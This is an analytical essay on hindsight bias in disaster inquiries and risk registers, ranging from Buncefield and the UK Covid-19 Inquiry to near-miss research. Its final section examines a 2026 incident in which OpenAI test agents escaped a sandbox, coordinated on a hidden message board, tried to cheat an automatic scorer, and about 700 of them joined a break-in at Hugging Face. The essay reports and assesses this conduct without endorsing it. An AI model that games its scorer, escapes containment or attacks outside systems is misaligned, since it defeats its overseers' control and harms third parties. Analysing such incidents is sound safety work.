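The tank that overflowed at Buncefield had a gauge to show the fuel level and a separate switch to stop the flow if the level rose too high, but both failed. *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), published by the regulators, found that the gauge had stuck 14 times between the end of August and the overflow. The switch could not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the right position. Staff already knew the gauge was unreliable, and repairing it properly would have cost little compared with an overflow, so they should have done it however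 many other warnings they had.

Before the explosion, operators and regulators had generally treated a large pool of burning petrol as the worst realistic accident at such a depot, and planners used that assumption to decide what people could build nearby. The official investigation board, chaired by Lord Newton, reported that the blast was much stronger than existing methods predicted for petrol vapour in the open air. Later research suggested that trees and undergrowth along the edge of the site had made the flames accelerate.

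The board also listed earlier vapour explosions at fuel depots, including Newark in New Jersey in 1983, Naples in 1985 and Saint-Herblain in France in 1991. To judge whether an explosion should therefore have been on the register, one needs to know how many depots had operated without one. Suppose there had been five such explosions in 40 years among 5,000 depots, or one for every 40,000 years of depot operation. The board put the cost of Buncefield at about £1 billion. At that cost, a precaution that halved the expected loss would be worth £12,500 a year to each depot. Someone who expected only a fire, costing perhaps £50 million, would have valued the same precaution at £625 a year.

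Hindsight can therefore bias a review through the size of the loss, even when the reviewer estimates the probability fairly. The £12,500 figure is right for a depot deciding what to do now, but a reviewer judging a decision from 2004 should use the loss that a competent engineer would have expected then.

The assumption about fires was so widespread that other depots' risk assessments probably had the same gap, so the omission is stronger evidence about the industry's knowledge than about Buncefield's managers. In October 2009, vapour clouds exploded at fuel depots in Puerto Rico and in Jaipur, India, within a week of each other, which showed that the danger was not peculiar to one site. These explosions are better evidence for the general lesson than Buncefield itself, because nobody drew the lesson from them, but they don't show how often depots overflow without exploding.

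### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

Heather Hallett, a former judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Its Module 1 report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), concludes that Britain was ill prepared for a catastrophic emergency and had planned for the wrong pandemic.

The British government publishes a national risk register, a shorter version of a confidential assessment. The 2017 edition listed two relevant risks.

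| Risk in the 2017 register | Possible deaths in Britain |
|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 20,000 to 750,000 |
| Emerging infectious diseases | Up to 100 |

Covid-19 belonged in the second row, emerging diseases, but its consequences were on the scale of the first. By the end of 2023 it had contributed to more than 230,000 deaths in Britain, over 2,000 times the register's figure for emerging diseases. The register had listed this type of danger but badly underestimated how large it could be.

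That estimate had some basis. SARS, the coronavirus that spread internationally in 2003, killed about 800 people worldwide and nobody in Britain. MERS, another coronavirus, caused an outbreak in South Korea in 2015 with 186 cases and 38 deaths. Doctors and officials had contained both outbreaks. But two outbreaks are little evidence of how bad the next could be, especially if a new virus spread before people had symptoms. A planner could have made that objection in 2017 without knowing about Covid-19.

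Officials had also received a fairly specific warning from Exercise Alice, which they held in February 2016 to simulate MERS reaching Britain. It led to a proposal to compare quarantine with self-isolation for people who had been in contact with a case, and it raised questions about contact tracing. Hallett criticised the failure to follow up the lessons of such exercises. Hindsight bias is a fairly weak objection to this criticism, because the people who took part in the exercise had identified the work themselves.

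The World Health Organization had warned about other diseases too. Its 2018 list of the diseases that most urgently needed research had one entry for SARS and MERS and seven others, including Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah, Zika and "Disease X", meaning an unknown pathogen. A government that prepared only for a coronavirus would have been lucky to choose correctly. Britain can fairly be criticised for relying on a single influenza scenario when it could have planned for diseases that spread in different ways.

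Hallett's recommendations mostly reflect that broader criticism. She proposed assessing a range of scenarios instead of a single reasonable worst case, a concept that Hine had already criticised after swine flu. She also recommended regular national exercises and outside challenge to official thinking. None of these measures depends on the next pandemic being caused by a coronavirus.

The inquiry did not base its case on a comparison with other countries' risk registers. The 2019 Global Health Security Index did compare countries' preparedness. It ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries, and both went on to suffer heavily. Critics often point instead to South Korea and Taiwan, which had prepared after experiencing MERS or SARS. But people usually choose those two because they did well in 2020, which is selecting on the outcome again. A fairer test would compare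 the estimates of deaths from a new respiratory virus in every country's 2019 register.

### Do inquiries follow their own warnings about hindsight?

Inquiry chairs know about hindsight bias, and some discuss it at length. In December 1988 three trains collided near Clapham Junction in London, killing 35 people. Anthony Hidden, the barrister who led the investigation, warned in his 1989 report that almost any decision can look worse in "the misleading light of hindsight".

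Hidden mostly heeded the warning in his findings. A technician had left an old wire connected at one end and loose at the other. The loose end touched its former terminal and stopped a signal from turning red. Besides identifying this mistake, Hidden explained that the technician had worked this way for years without correction and had taken one day off in the previous 13 weeks. He criticised the railway for not having someone else count the wires, which would have revealed the error. An instruction issued in 1987 already called for such a count, so he was applying a standard that existed before the crash.

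Hidden also criticised British Rail for failing to learn from earlier wiring errors, including dangerous signal failures near Oxted in 1985. This criticism relies more on hindsight, because how much those failures should have stood out depends on how many other kinds of signalling fault the railway was dealing with at the time.

Robert Francis, a barrister, led the public inquiry into why the NHS had allowed appalling care to continue at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust, between 2005 and 2009. In his 2013 report, he remarked on how many witnesses said that things were clear only with the benefit of hindsight. He distinguished between people who understandably lacked a piece of information and people who had it but gave it too little weight.

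The distinction is useful, but hindsight can distort one half of it more than the other. Documents can show whether a manager had received a report, but how much weight the report deserved is a matter of judgement. Fischhoff's students made that kind of judgement differently once they knew who had won the war.

Francis had an advantage over the other inquiries because some of his evidence compared the hospital with others. Figures published in 2007 showed about 27% more deaths at Mid Staffordshire than a statistical model predicted for the patients treated there. The same model covered hospital trusts across England, including those with no scandal. Managers responded largely by looking for errors in how staff had recorded patients' illnesses. Experts still disagree about how well such figures measure the quality of care, and a high one can be a false alarm. But the high figure and the complaints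 from patients and families were both reasons to inspect the wards as well as the records.

### Unforeseeable or negligent?

Many safety researchers think inquiries still make accidents look too simple. *Complexity in simulation-based education* notes that these researchers often cite hindsight bias as a reason why investigations teach less than they could. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, Sidney Dekker, one of the best-known critics, compares people before an accident to people inside a tunnel. The people inside see only what is around them, while the investigator stands outside and sees where the tunnel leads. Dekker objects to sentences that begin "they should have", because they describe what did not happen and do not explain why people's actions made sense to them. He also criticises investigators who arrange fragments scattered across months of records into a pattern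 that nobody at the time could have seen.

In *737-Cabriolet* (2011), the sociologist John Downer argues that some accidents happen because engineers hold a reasonable belief that turns out to be false. His main example is an Aloha Airlines jet that lost a large section of its roof in flight in 1988. Investigators blamed the airline's failure to find cracks and weakened joints, but Downer argues that engineers did not fully understand how small cracks could join up in an ageing aircraft. No test can check every assumption behind a complex machine, so he expects some accidents like this to happen however careful people are.

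Downer's *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) suggests why officials explaining a disaster may prefer to find negligence. If one company made avoidable mistakes, everyone else can go on trusting the same methods of assessing risk, but if competent people used those methods properly and still missed the danger, other plants' assessments are in doubt too. Blaming a poor register can therefore be more comfortable than admitting that a good one might have had the same gap.

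The Buncefield explosion fits Downer's argument well, because the industry's methods underestimated it. The argument doesn't fit the stuck gauge at Buncefield, which staff had seen stick repeatedly, or the failed pressure test at Macondo, where the crew had the reading in front of them. Investigators should still ask, as Dekker would, why they carried on, though explaining the decision doesn't excuse it. It would be a mistake to call these dangers unforeseeable just because other parts of the same disasters were.

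Whether an inquiry should use hindsight also depends on its purpose. British law forbids public inquiries to rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, and under international rules, air accident investigations exist to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. An investigator trying to prevent future accidents should use hindsight, just as a hospital that has flooded should when it next revises its risk register.

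Inquiry reports tend to mix prevention with blame. The same chapter may recommend a new precaution and criticise the people who lacked it, and readers can easily take the precaution's present value as proof that it was negligent not to have it before the disaster.

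## Studies that include organisations with no disaster

Most risk registers are private, so researchers need a public substitute to compare organisations that had a disaster with those that did not. One substitute is the Form 10-K, an annual report that American law requires listed companies to file. All but the smaller companies must include a section on the risks that could hurt their investors. Each report has a date, and anyone can search thousands of them at once. Researchers could test these reports against Covid-19 because it hit almost the whole economy within weeks but hurt some industries much more than others.

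### How many companies had mentioned a pandemic

Two finance researchers downloaded the reports that American companies filed in 2018, more than a year before Covid-19. They excluded healthcare and drug companies, which routinely mention diseases, and kept 2,427 reports. A program searched each report's risk section for 18 terms, including "pandemic", "epidemic", "avian flu", "SARS" and "health concerns".

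Only 509 reports, or 21%, contained any of the terms. "Pandemic" appeared in 12.6% of them and "coronavirus" in none. CNO Financial, an insurance group, used the word "pandemic" more than any other company, but in its two paragraphs on disasters and pandemics it did little more than acknowledge that one could happen.

Inquiries usually lack a survey of ordinary organisations like this one. Suppose an investigator found that eight of ten companies ruined by the pandemic had left it out of their risk sections. By the formula given earlier, the ratio of disaster rates would be (8 ÷ 2) × (0.21 ÷ 0.79), or about 1.06, so she could learn almost nothing from the omission.

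The researchers also tested whether the most exposed companies were the ones that gave warning. For each industry, they compared the share of companies that mentioned a pandemic-related term with the average stock return between 3 February and 23 March 2020. If managers understood their exposure, stocks should have fallen furthest in the industries where the largest share of companies gave warning, producing a strong negative correlation. The correlation was +0.137, and the researchers concluded that managers had failed to identify their exposure.

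That conclusion is stronger than the figure supports. With about 45 industries, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.137 runs from roughly −0.16 to +0.41. The interval is evidence against the strong negative correlation the researchers expected, but a weak negative correlation is still possible.

The oil industry also distorts the comparison. It had the worst returns, losing nearly 60%, and fewer than 6% of its companies had used any of the terms, so it raises the correlation. But Saudi Arabia and Russia began a price war in the same weeks. The researchers mention the price war and still write that, in hindsight, oil executives should have warned their shareholders. Excluding oil altogether would also be wrong, because the pandemic had cut demand for oil, which helped lower its price.

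At the other end, 68% of food companies and 50% of sweet and soft-drink makers used at least one term, and both industries did better than almost any other. Some of these companies probably meant something other than a pandemic. A soft-drink maker's "health concerns" may be about sugar, and a poultry producer's "avian flu" may be about its birds. The phrase "localized illnesses" appeared only in the restaurant chain Chipotle's report. A word search counts these the same as a warning that the economy might shut down.

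### What the word search left out

The reports dated from 2018, so knowledge of Covid-19 could not have influenced them, but it did influence the choice of search terms. The researchers searched for pandemics because one had happened. If a solar storm had disabled the world's satellites instead, somebody would have searched for solar storms and might well have found an even lower percentage.

They do give evidence from before 2020 that companies should have considered the risk, including warnings from the World Health Organization and Bill Gates and the outbreaks of SARS, MERS and Ebola. This is a fair reason to think a pandemic belonged on a list of serious dangers, but many other dangers did too, and nobody counted how often companies mentioned those.

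The researchers also did not score the dangers that companies listed but that never arrived. Southwest Airlines warned of fires, floods, earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes, power loss, war and computer viruses, among other things. Sears Hometown, a retailer, used 11,844 words to describe its risks. If companies are scored only on whether they listed a pandemic, one that listed 300 dangers without thought would pass, while one that chose 15 carefully could easily fail.

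A fairer test would start with, say, 50 dangers taken from a source published in 2017 and count how many companies had mentioned each one. Without that comparison, the 21% figure for pandemics doesn't show whether managers were perceptive. They would look quite perceptive if only 5% of companies had mentioned the average danger on the list, but much worse if the average was 40%.

### Did the companies that warned have more to lose?

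Comparing individual companies gives more favourable results than comparing industries. KLU's *COVID-19 Paper*, a summary of research at Kühne Logistics University in Germany, covers more than 3,400 American reports filed in 2019, 19% of which included a warning of an epidemic or pandemic. Between January and June 2020, the share prices of the companies that had warned were more volatile than those of the others. These share prices reacted worse to the travel ban of mid-March and rose more when the American government announced a $2 trillion stimulus.

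Companies whose fortunes depended heavily on the pandemic would behave this way, so the warnings may have reflected real exposure. Alternatively, investors may have treated these companies as riskier because they had read the warnings. This second explanation holds only if investors read risk sections, but earlier research found that investors downloaded the average annual report only about 28 times in the two days around its filing. Keno Theile, one of the researchers, cautioned that the team could explain the causes only once markets had settled.

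*Are Disclosures of Pandemics as a Source of Risk Informative?* (Theile, Hoberg and Singhal, 2021) studied only companies that had listed pandemics as a risk. Across 792 of them, Covid-19 raised the volatility of daily stock returns by a median of 6.18% to 10.02% more than expected. The increase was smaller at companies with more cash and other liquid assets, but the share of sales made abroad made no difference. These results can show that companies listing the risk were more exposed than others only if the expected volatility was based on companies that had not listed it.

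Most pandemic warnings contained little detail. *Pandemic risk disclosure in integrated reports* (Roberts, Jang and Mubako, 2023) examined the last reports that 489 companies in six regions issued before 2020. Of these companies, 15.5% disclosed anything related to pandemic risk, and the study classed 71.1% of those disclosures as boilerplate. That leaves about 22 companies, or 4.5%, that disclosed something specific.

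Roberts and her co-authors measure this against what they call clear warnings of an "inevitability and imminence" of a global pandemic. Experts had long said that another pandemic was bound to come, but nobody in early 2019 knew that it was less than a year away. Judging a company against the word "imminence" therefore relies on hindsight.

### What a legal disclosure shows about an internal register

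Companies list risks in their annual reports to tell investors what could reduce the value of their shares, and to protect themselves if investors sue. Neither purpose requires the company to give each risk an owner, a treatment or an estimate of likelihood. A company can therefore mention pandemics in its annual report even if no manager has ever discussed them. It can also omit them when its internal register has a detailed entry, because its lawyers thought the risk too small to matter to investors or believed that "natural disasters" covered it.

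Britain's national risk register shows how much public and internal lists of risks can differ. According to the UK Government (2023), the 2023 edition was the first to match the structure and content of the classified assessment behind it. CLTR, a British research organisation, notes in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* that this edition contained 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020, and that many of the added risks had previously appeared only in the classified document. Anyone who had treated the 2020 list as everything the government was considering would have wrongly concluded that it had overlooked many risks.

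Annual reports are good evidence of what companies told the public on a given date, and a large collection of them shows how common it was to mention a particular risk, but they are weak evidence of what the companies knew or did. If 21% of companies mentioned pandemics, the share that listed them on an internal risk register could be higher or lower.

Internal risk registers are hard to find for projects that were not chosen because they had failed. *Valuing Rigor in the Risk Management Process* (Dillon, Klein and colleagues, 2019) describes some from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Seven projects of the same class, all in the same phase, had recorded 2, 4, 17, 21, 26, 65 and 121 risks over two years. If the project with 2 risks had failed, investigators would almost certainly have found that its register omitted the cause. They would have been much less likely to find such an omission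 in the register with 121, even if that project's managers understood the danger no better.

Dillon and her colleagues also asked ten project managers to rate thirteen ways of finding and analysing risks on a scale from 1 to 5. Trade studies, which compare alternative designs, averaged 4.3. Independent reviews averaged 3.0, and a common view was that their value lay in preparing for them. Ten people are too few to settle the question, but the preparation may also be the most useful part of an audit.

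Listing a risk can do harm. Dillon and colleagues cite research suggesting that when a problem had been expected, managers are more inclined to continue and commit more resources, because the project seems to be on track. They think this is most likely when the register names a risk but nobody has worked out its consequences.

### Scoring a national risk register

A national register ought to be easier to test, because each edition is a dated list of things that could go wrong in one country. The collection *National Risk Register (NRR) of Civil Emergencies* (UK Government, 2013) contains editions from 2008, 2010, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2017, and others have followed. Yet nobody appears to have published a study that scores past editions against later events and counts both the listed risks that did not occur and the events the register missed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry did examine the pandemic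 entries, but it did so because a pandemic had occurred.

Anyone scoring a register would need probabilities and a period over which to test them. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) puts 95 risks into five bands of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. These likelihoods cover five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks. The 2020 edition covered two years, according to Hall's *Risk register*. A flood in the fourth year after publication would therefore count when scoring the 2026 edition but not the 2020 one.

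Statisticians often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (probability − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an edition gave each of 20 risks a 15% chance, and three of them occurred.

| How the register treated the 20 risks | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Listed them all at 15% | 0.1275 |
| Omitted them all, which counts as 0% | 0.15 |
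| Listed them all at 50% | 0.25 |

A scorer who counted only misses would rate the two listings equally, and both above the omission. The Brier score penalises the exaggerated register most heavily. The 17 risks that did not occur are roughly what a forecast of 15% implies, so the score does not count them as 17 mistakes.

The lowest band is nearly impossible to test. If 30 independent risks each have a 0.2% chance of occurring over five years, there is a 94% chance that none of them occurs. If the government has underestimated them all tenfold, that chance is still 55%. Distinguishing the two cases with any confidence would take about 20 years, when the chance that none has occurred would be 79% if the estimates were right and 9% if they were tenfold too low.

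Scorers would also have to decide what counts as a match, preferably before they look at any events. The register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, and in the 2026 scenario for an unknown disease, up to half the population has symptoms. It is unclear whether a pandemic that made 10% of people ill should count as that event. *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (UK Government), from the 2015 edition, separates pandemic influenza from emerging infectious diseases, as does the 2017 edition, so which risk Covid-19 matches depends on whether the scorer goes by the type of virus or the scale of the harm.

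Finding the misses would be the most laborious step, because it requires a list of every emergency above a fixed level of harm, compiled by people who have not read the register. The threshold would have to be low. The OBR, Britain's fiscal watchdog, noted that 32 of the 38 risks in the 2020 edition had an indicative economic impact below £1 billion, and emergencies of that size are much more numerous than pandemics.

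A scorer should also credit each edition only for events that happened after it was published. The 2026 register has a new entry for "digital resilience failure", which draws on a global IT outage in July 2024, and its entry on national power cuts includes lessons from the 2025 power cut in Spain and Portugal. These were sensible additions, but they are not predictions of those events. A longer list is also likely to include more disasters by chance, so a scorer should expect fewer misses from 95 risks than from 38, even if the government has become no better at choosing them.

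### How a lucky escape can look like safety

Researchers can also study organisations that had no disaster by looking at near misses. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses the term for good outcomes that depended on chance, excluding those achieved by last-minute heroics. A hospital has had a near miss in this sense if a nearby river rises to its basement door and stops.

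People tend to treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Ratings after a near miss were similar to those after a success, and both differed significantly from ratings after a failure, so outcome bias favoured the manager who had a near miss.

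In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures, and gave one of them an extra paragraph about near misses. People who knew about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A risk committee could similarly take a danger less and less seriously while leaving "2%" on the register year after year, and an auditor who read only that number would not notice the change.

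Being reassured by a near miss isn't always a mistake. How a near miss should change an estimate depends on what people were unsure about and on how much of the event they record. Suppose a hospital committee thinks the river reaches the basement door in either 2% or 20% of years, with both equally likely, and knows that the door gives way half the time. It estimates a 5.5% chance of a flooded basement each year. One winter the river reaches the door, and the door holds.

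| What the committee records | Revised chance of a flood each year |
|---|---|
| "No flood this year" | 5.3% |
| "The river reached the door, and the door held" | 9.2% |

Both entries are true, and the committee has drawn the correct conclusion from each. But the first omits the important fact that the river came so high. If the committee already knew how often the river rises but was unsure about the door, the same winter should reassure it a little. For example, if it thought the door was equally likely to be one that holds 90% of the time or one that holds 50% of the time, one success raises the probability that it has the better door from 50% to 64%.

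How people describe a near miss has a similar effect. AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, summarises research that separates "resilient" near misses, described as cases where safeguards worked, from "vulnerable" ones, described as cases where only luck prevented harm. People take fewer precautions after the resilient version. After the vulnerable version, they take about as many as people who have heard of no near miss. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes Tinsley and her co-authors as saying that people who see near misses as disasters that did not occur go on to make riskier decisions.

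Much of this work comes from one group of researchers, but newer experiments suggest that people mistake luck for ability even when chance is obvious. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants predicted five coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. The options ran from a guaranteed 25 cents to $8 for a perfect score, doubling at each step. Betting on at least three correct had the highest average payoff, $1, because it paid $2 half the time. In three experiments, people who had happened to guess well chose riskier bets. A first experiment with a cruder measure of risk-taking found no such effect.

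Near misses outside the laboratory are often used to support a different claim, that warning signs come before disasters. Avoision's blog post *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019) quotes researchers who had spent seven years on the subject and reported that "multiple near misses preceded (and foreshadowed) every disaster" they had studied. These researchers had started with disasters and looked back. If 95% of similar organisations without a disaster also had several near misses, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.05. In that case, having had near misses would not identify the organisations in danger, though near misses may still be worth investigating because they show how a system could fail.

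Data on ordinary operations avoid that problem. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of faults recorded in flight on uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA was more likely to recognise near misses when its leaders had stressed safety and the importance of a project. An auditor may therefore see reported near misses rise because staff are paying closer attention, not because the system has become more dangerous.

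### Finding lessons in random numbers

Statistical studies have often found that organisations improve after their own failures. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, for instance, found that an organisation's satellite launches became more likely to succeed as its failures accumulated. Researchers who watched people at work tended to find the opposite. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson concluded from a detailed study of nursing that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff met every day.

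Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, suspected that the statistical method was partly responsible for findings that organisations learn from failure. Researchers commonly predict each result from running totals of the organisation's past successes and failures. If a higher total of failures goes with a lower chance of failing next time, they interpret this as learning.

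Bennett and Snyder tested the method on a simulated organisation that could not learn. They randomly generated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. In the example they print, the method produced a statistically significant estimate that each past failure cut the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, three times the true failure rate. When they repeated the exercise 1,000 times, a sound test would have given a false positive in about 5% of the datasets, but this one did so in closer to half.

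One cause is easiest to see in the attempts between one failure and the next. During that stretch, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes rises. The stretch by definition ends in a failure, so successes seem to make failure more likely. The number of past failures then rises by one and a new run of successes begins, so it looks as if people learned from the failure.

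The other cause is that running totals drift and never settle around an average. Ordinary significance tests assume that past shocks fade. In a running total they never do, so the usual threshold for significance is much too easy to cross.

Bennett and Snyder suggest counting only the failures among a fixed number of recent attempts. On random data, this method showed no learning on average. They then added learning to the data by making each failure among the last five attempts lower the next attempt's 10% chance of failure by one percentage point. The method estimated this effect correctly.

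Bennett and Snyder tried both methods on American liver transplants, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day, which happened in about 1.1% of cases. With the usual method, each earlier death appeared to lower the risk to the next patient by about 0.18 percentage points, based on 41,704 transplants at centres that opened in 1989 or later. When they assigned the deaths at random, so that there was no learning to detect, the apparent benefit was 0.35 points, about twice as large.

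Applying the corrected method to almost all of the 111,719 transplants performed between 1989 and 2011 showed little sign of learning. After a patient had died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was about 70% more likely to die, although the risk could have been anywhere from 1% to 2.5%. Deaths further back in the previous ten transplants had no clear association with the next result.

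One death need not have caused the next, since a short-staffed week could have contributed to both. The data also identify only the centre, so one surgeon may have learned a great deal from a death while a colleague operated on the next patient. A method that covers only the previous ten transplants will also miss improvements that take years, such as a redesigned procedure. Bennett and Snyder say explicitly that they have not ruled out learning from failure.

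A narrower question proposed for future work is whether performance after a failure depends on a particular management practice. For risk registers, this would mean comparing organisations that revise their register after every failure with those that do not, and checking whether the first group has fewer failures over its next few attempts. The comparison would need many organisations and frequent failures, so it would be easier to do in hospitals than in industries where a disaster happens once in a generation.

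## The AI developers' incidents of 2026 as a sample

Only a few companies train frontier AI models, but their test environments failed dozens of times in 2026. In many of these cases, the developer itself decided whether to look for the failure and whether to tell anyone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, using software tools over many steps with little human direction. The test, called ExploitGym, took place in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

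According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents reached the internet on 8 July through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

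Three investigators from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal the solutions, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept a cheated answer.

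### Whether OpenAI had listed the danger

OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covered part of this danger. The April 2025 version tracked cybersecurity as one of three dangerous capabilities and listed the undermining of safeguards as a subject for further research. But it dealt with severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It also called for safeguards during development only at the top capability level, "Critical". The level below, "High", required them only before deployment, which left a gap for a model that OpenAI never meant to deploy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out a similar gap in European rules, which may not cover the internal research model.

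The sandbox is better evidence that OpenAI had thought of the danger. OpenAI said in August that its network controls were intended to prevent uncontrolled outbound activity and contact with prohibited destinations. But the controls were already in place before July, so somebody had considered that an agent might try to get out.

Cheating was also a known problem that OpenAI had been studying for a decade. In May 2026, METR published an analysis of 44 cases of misalignment, in which a model did something its developer did not intend. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary of that analysis, at least 16% of successful runs on the longest tasks involved cheating.

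The break-in counts as a miss only on a strict reading of these documents. OpenAI had anticipated that an agent might get past the network controls during a test, and had tried to prevent it. The Preparedness Framework had no entry for the much more specific danger of hundreds of agents jointly attacking another company. On the broader reading, the break-in resembles the Macondo blowout, where BP had named the danger but its precautions failed.

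### What staff saw from late May

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the simplest version of the criticism, that OpenAI failed to notice and act on several warning signs. OpenAI's report gives the details.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
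| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service | Rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that a team saw the message board on several occasions, including in late May, and decided not to intervene or tell senior staff. This description fits 27 June fairly well, but for May OpenAI says only that a team observed the activity, so a deliberate decision to ignore it is Mowshowitz's inference. OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or see how significant the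 communication between agents was. Somebody had therefore failed to pass on what the earlier teams knew.

Readers of the report can easily overestimate how much staff knew. OpenAI's table of key events has 21 entries dated before 8 July, but OpenAI describes staff noticing trouble on only three occasions in that period. In one of the most striking entries, from 26 May, agents used other people's exposed credentials to set up pages on Hugging Face. OpenAI says this came from unrelated research, and the company has found no evidence connecting it to the July break-in, although it looks like a rehearsal in hindsight.

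OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts its staff were handling at the time. The nearest available figure comes from a lawsuit that California filed on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. State Attorney General Rob Bonta counts the Hugging Face break-in as one of them. If the others were much less serious, only about one in 80 led to a breach on this scale. That is a rough guide at best, because OpenAI may have found some of the incidents only later.

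Even a signal that is usually a false alarm can justify a cheap precaution. Suppose that pausing a test for two days costs $100,000 and would prevent a breach costing $20 million. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a breach is above 0.5%, so it is worthwhile at a chance of 1 in 80, or 1.25%.

The May and June signals also had features that should have set them apart from routine cheating. In May agents had reached the internet, which many others may only have tried to do. They were also communicating with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. Staff could have seen from this that the sandbox was no longer isolating agents, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. The control that agents had gained by 5 July was more serious still, because many separate runs depended on the same package service.

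### How foreseeable was it?

Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Prosecutors wrote those words after the attack, in a complaint meant to win a case. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that no court has ruled on the allegations.

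The best argument that the incident was foreseeable relies on choices OpenAI made before July. It trained a model to persist and to work with other agents, then set it hacking tasks with some of its safeguards off. The test's creators had said some tasks might be impossible. Staff then saw agents defeat parts of the sandbox three times, but OpenAI resumed testing two days after the most serious case.

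Employees may have warned executives as well. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) excerpts a New York Times account of emails from two employees who worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so that models could be released on time. Because the emails predate the attack and concern a safeguard that failed, they are better evidence than later recollections. But, as with the North Sea warning before the Macondo blowout, their importance depends partly on how many similar complaints executives received.

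In its defence, OpenAI says this was an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It says it knows of no earlier unauthorised attack by a group of agents. The agents also found flaws that the package service's developer had not known about. After 5 July OpenAI blocked the route it had discovered, and the agents found another.

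The outside investigators' experience also supports the defence. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the team's understanding of events changed greatly on its last visit, when it received much fuller data. If experts who knew the outcome and had over a thousand transcripts could misread the agents' aims, an on-call responder with one alert could hardly have worked them out in June.

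However, the combination was less of a coincidence than OpenAI suggests. In its own testing, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they worked. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task looks for other ways to pass, so it is more likely to find messages from agents doing the same. Anyone who multiplied the chances of the three conditions as if they were independent would have greatly underestimated the danger.

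OpenAI published those figures after the attack, but it could have checked earlier how agents behaved on tasks that no model had solved. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* makes the related point that the escape happened in a part of the scenario space that testers had sampled too little. To find such a gap, testers need to vary the conditions systematically, but they do not need to predict which company the agents will attack.

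The criticism of OpenAI for continuing on 27 June and for resuming so soon after 5 July does not depend on hindsight, because staff already had direct evidence that agents could defeat the sandbox. It would be much less fair to say that staff should have expected 700 agents to break into Hugging Face. The case against OpenAI over the May signal is also weaker, since little is public about who saw it and what they understood.

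### What the outside investigation could check

The METR and Redwood investigators could not determine whether staff should have acted sooner, because OpenAI had limited their work to events between 26 June and 13 July. Almost all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later, which may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The May events and OpenAI's response were outside the scope of their work. Most of the public evidence about missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report.

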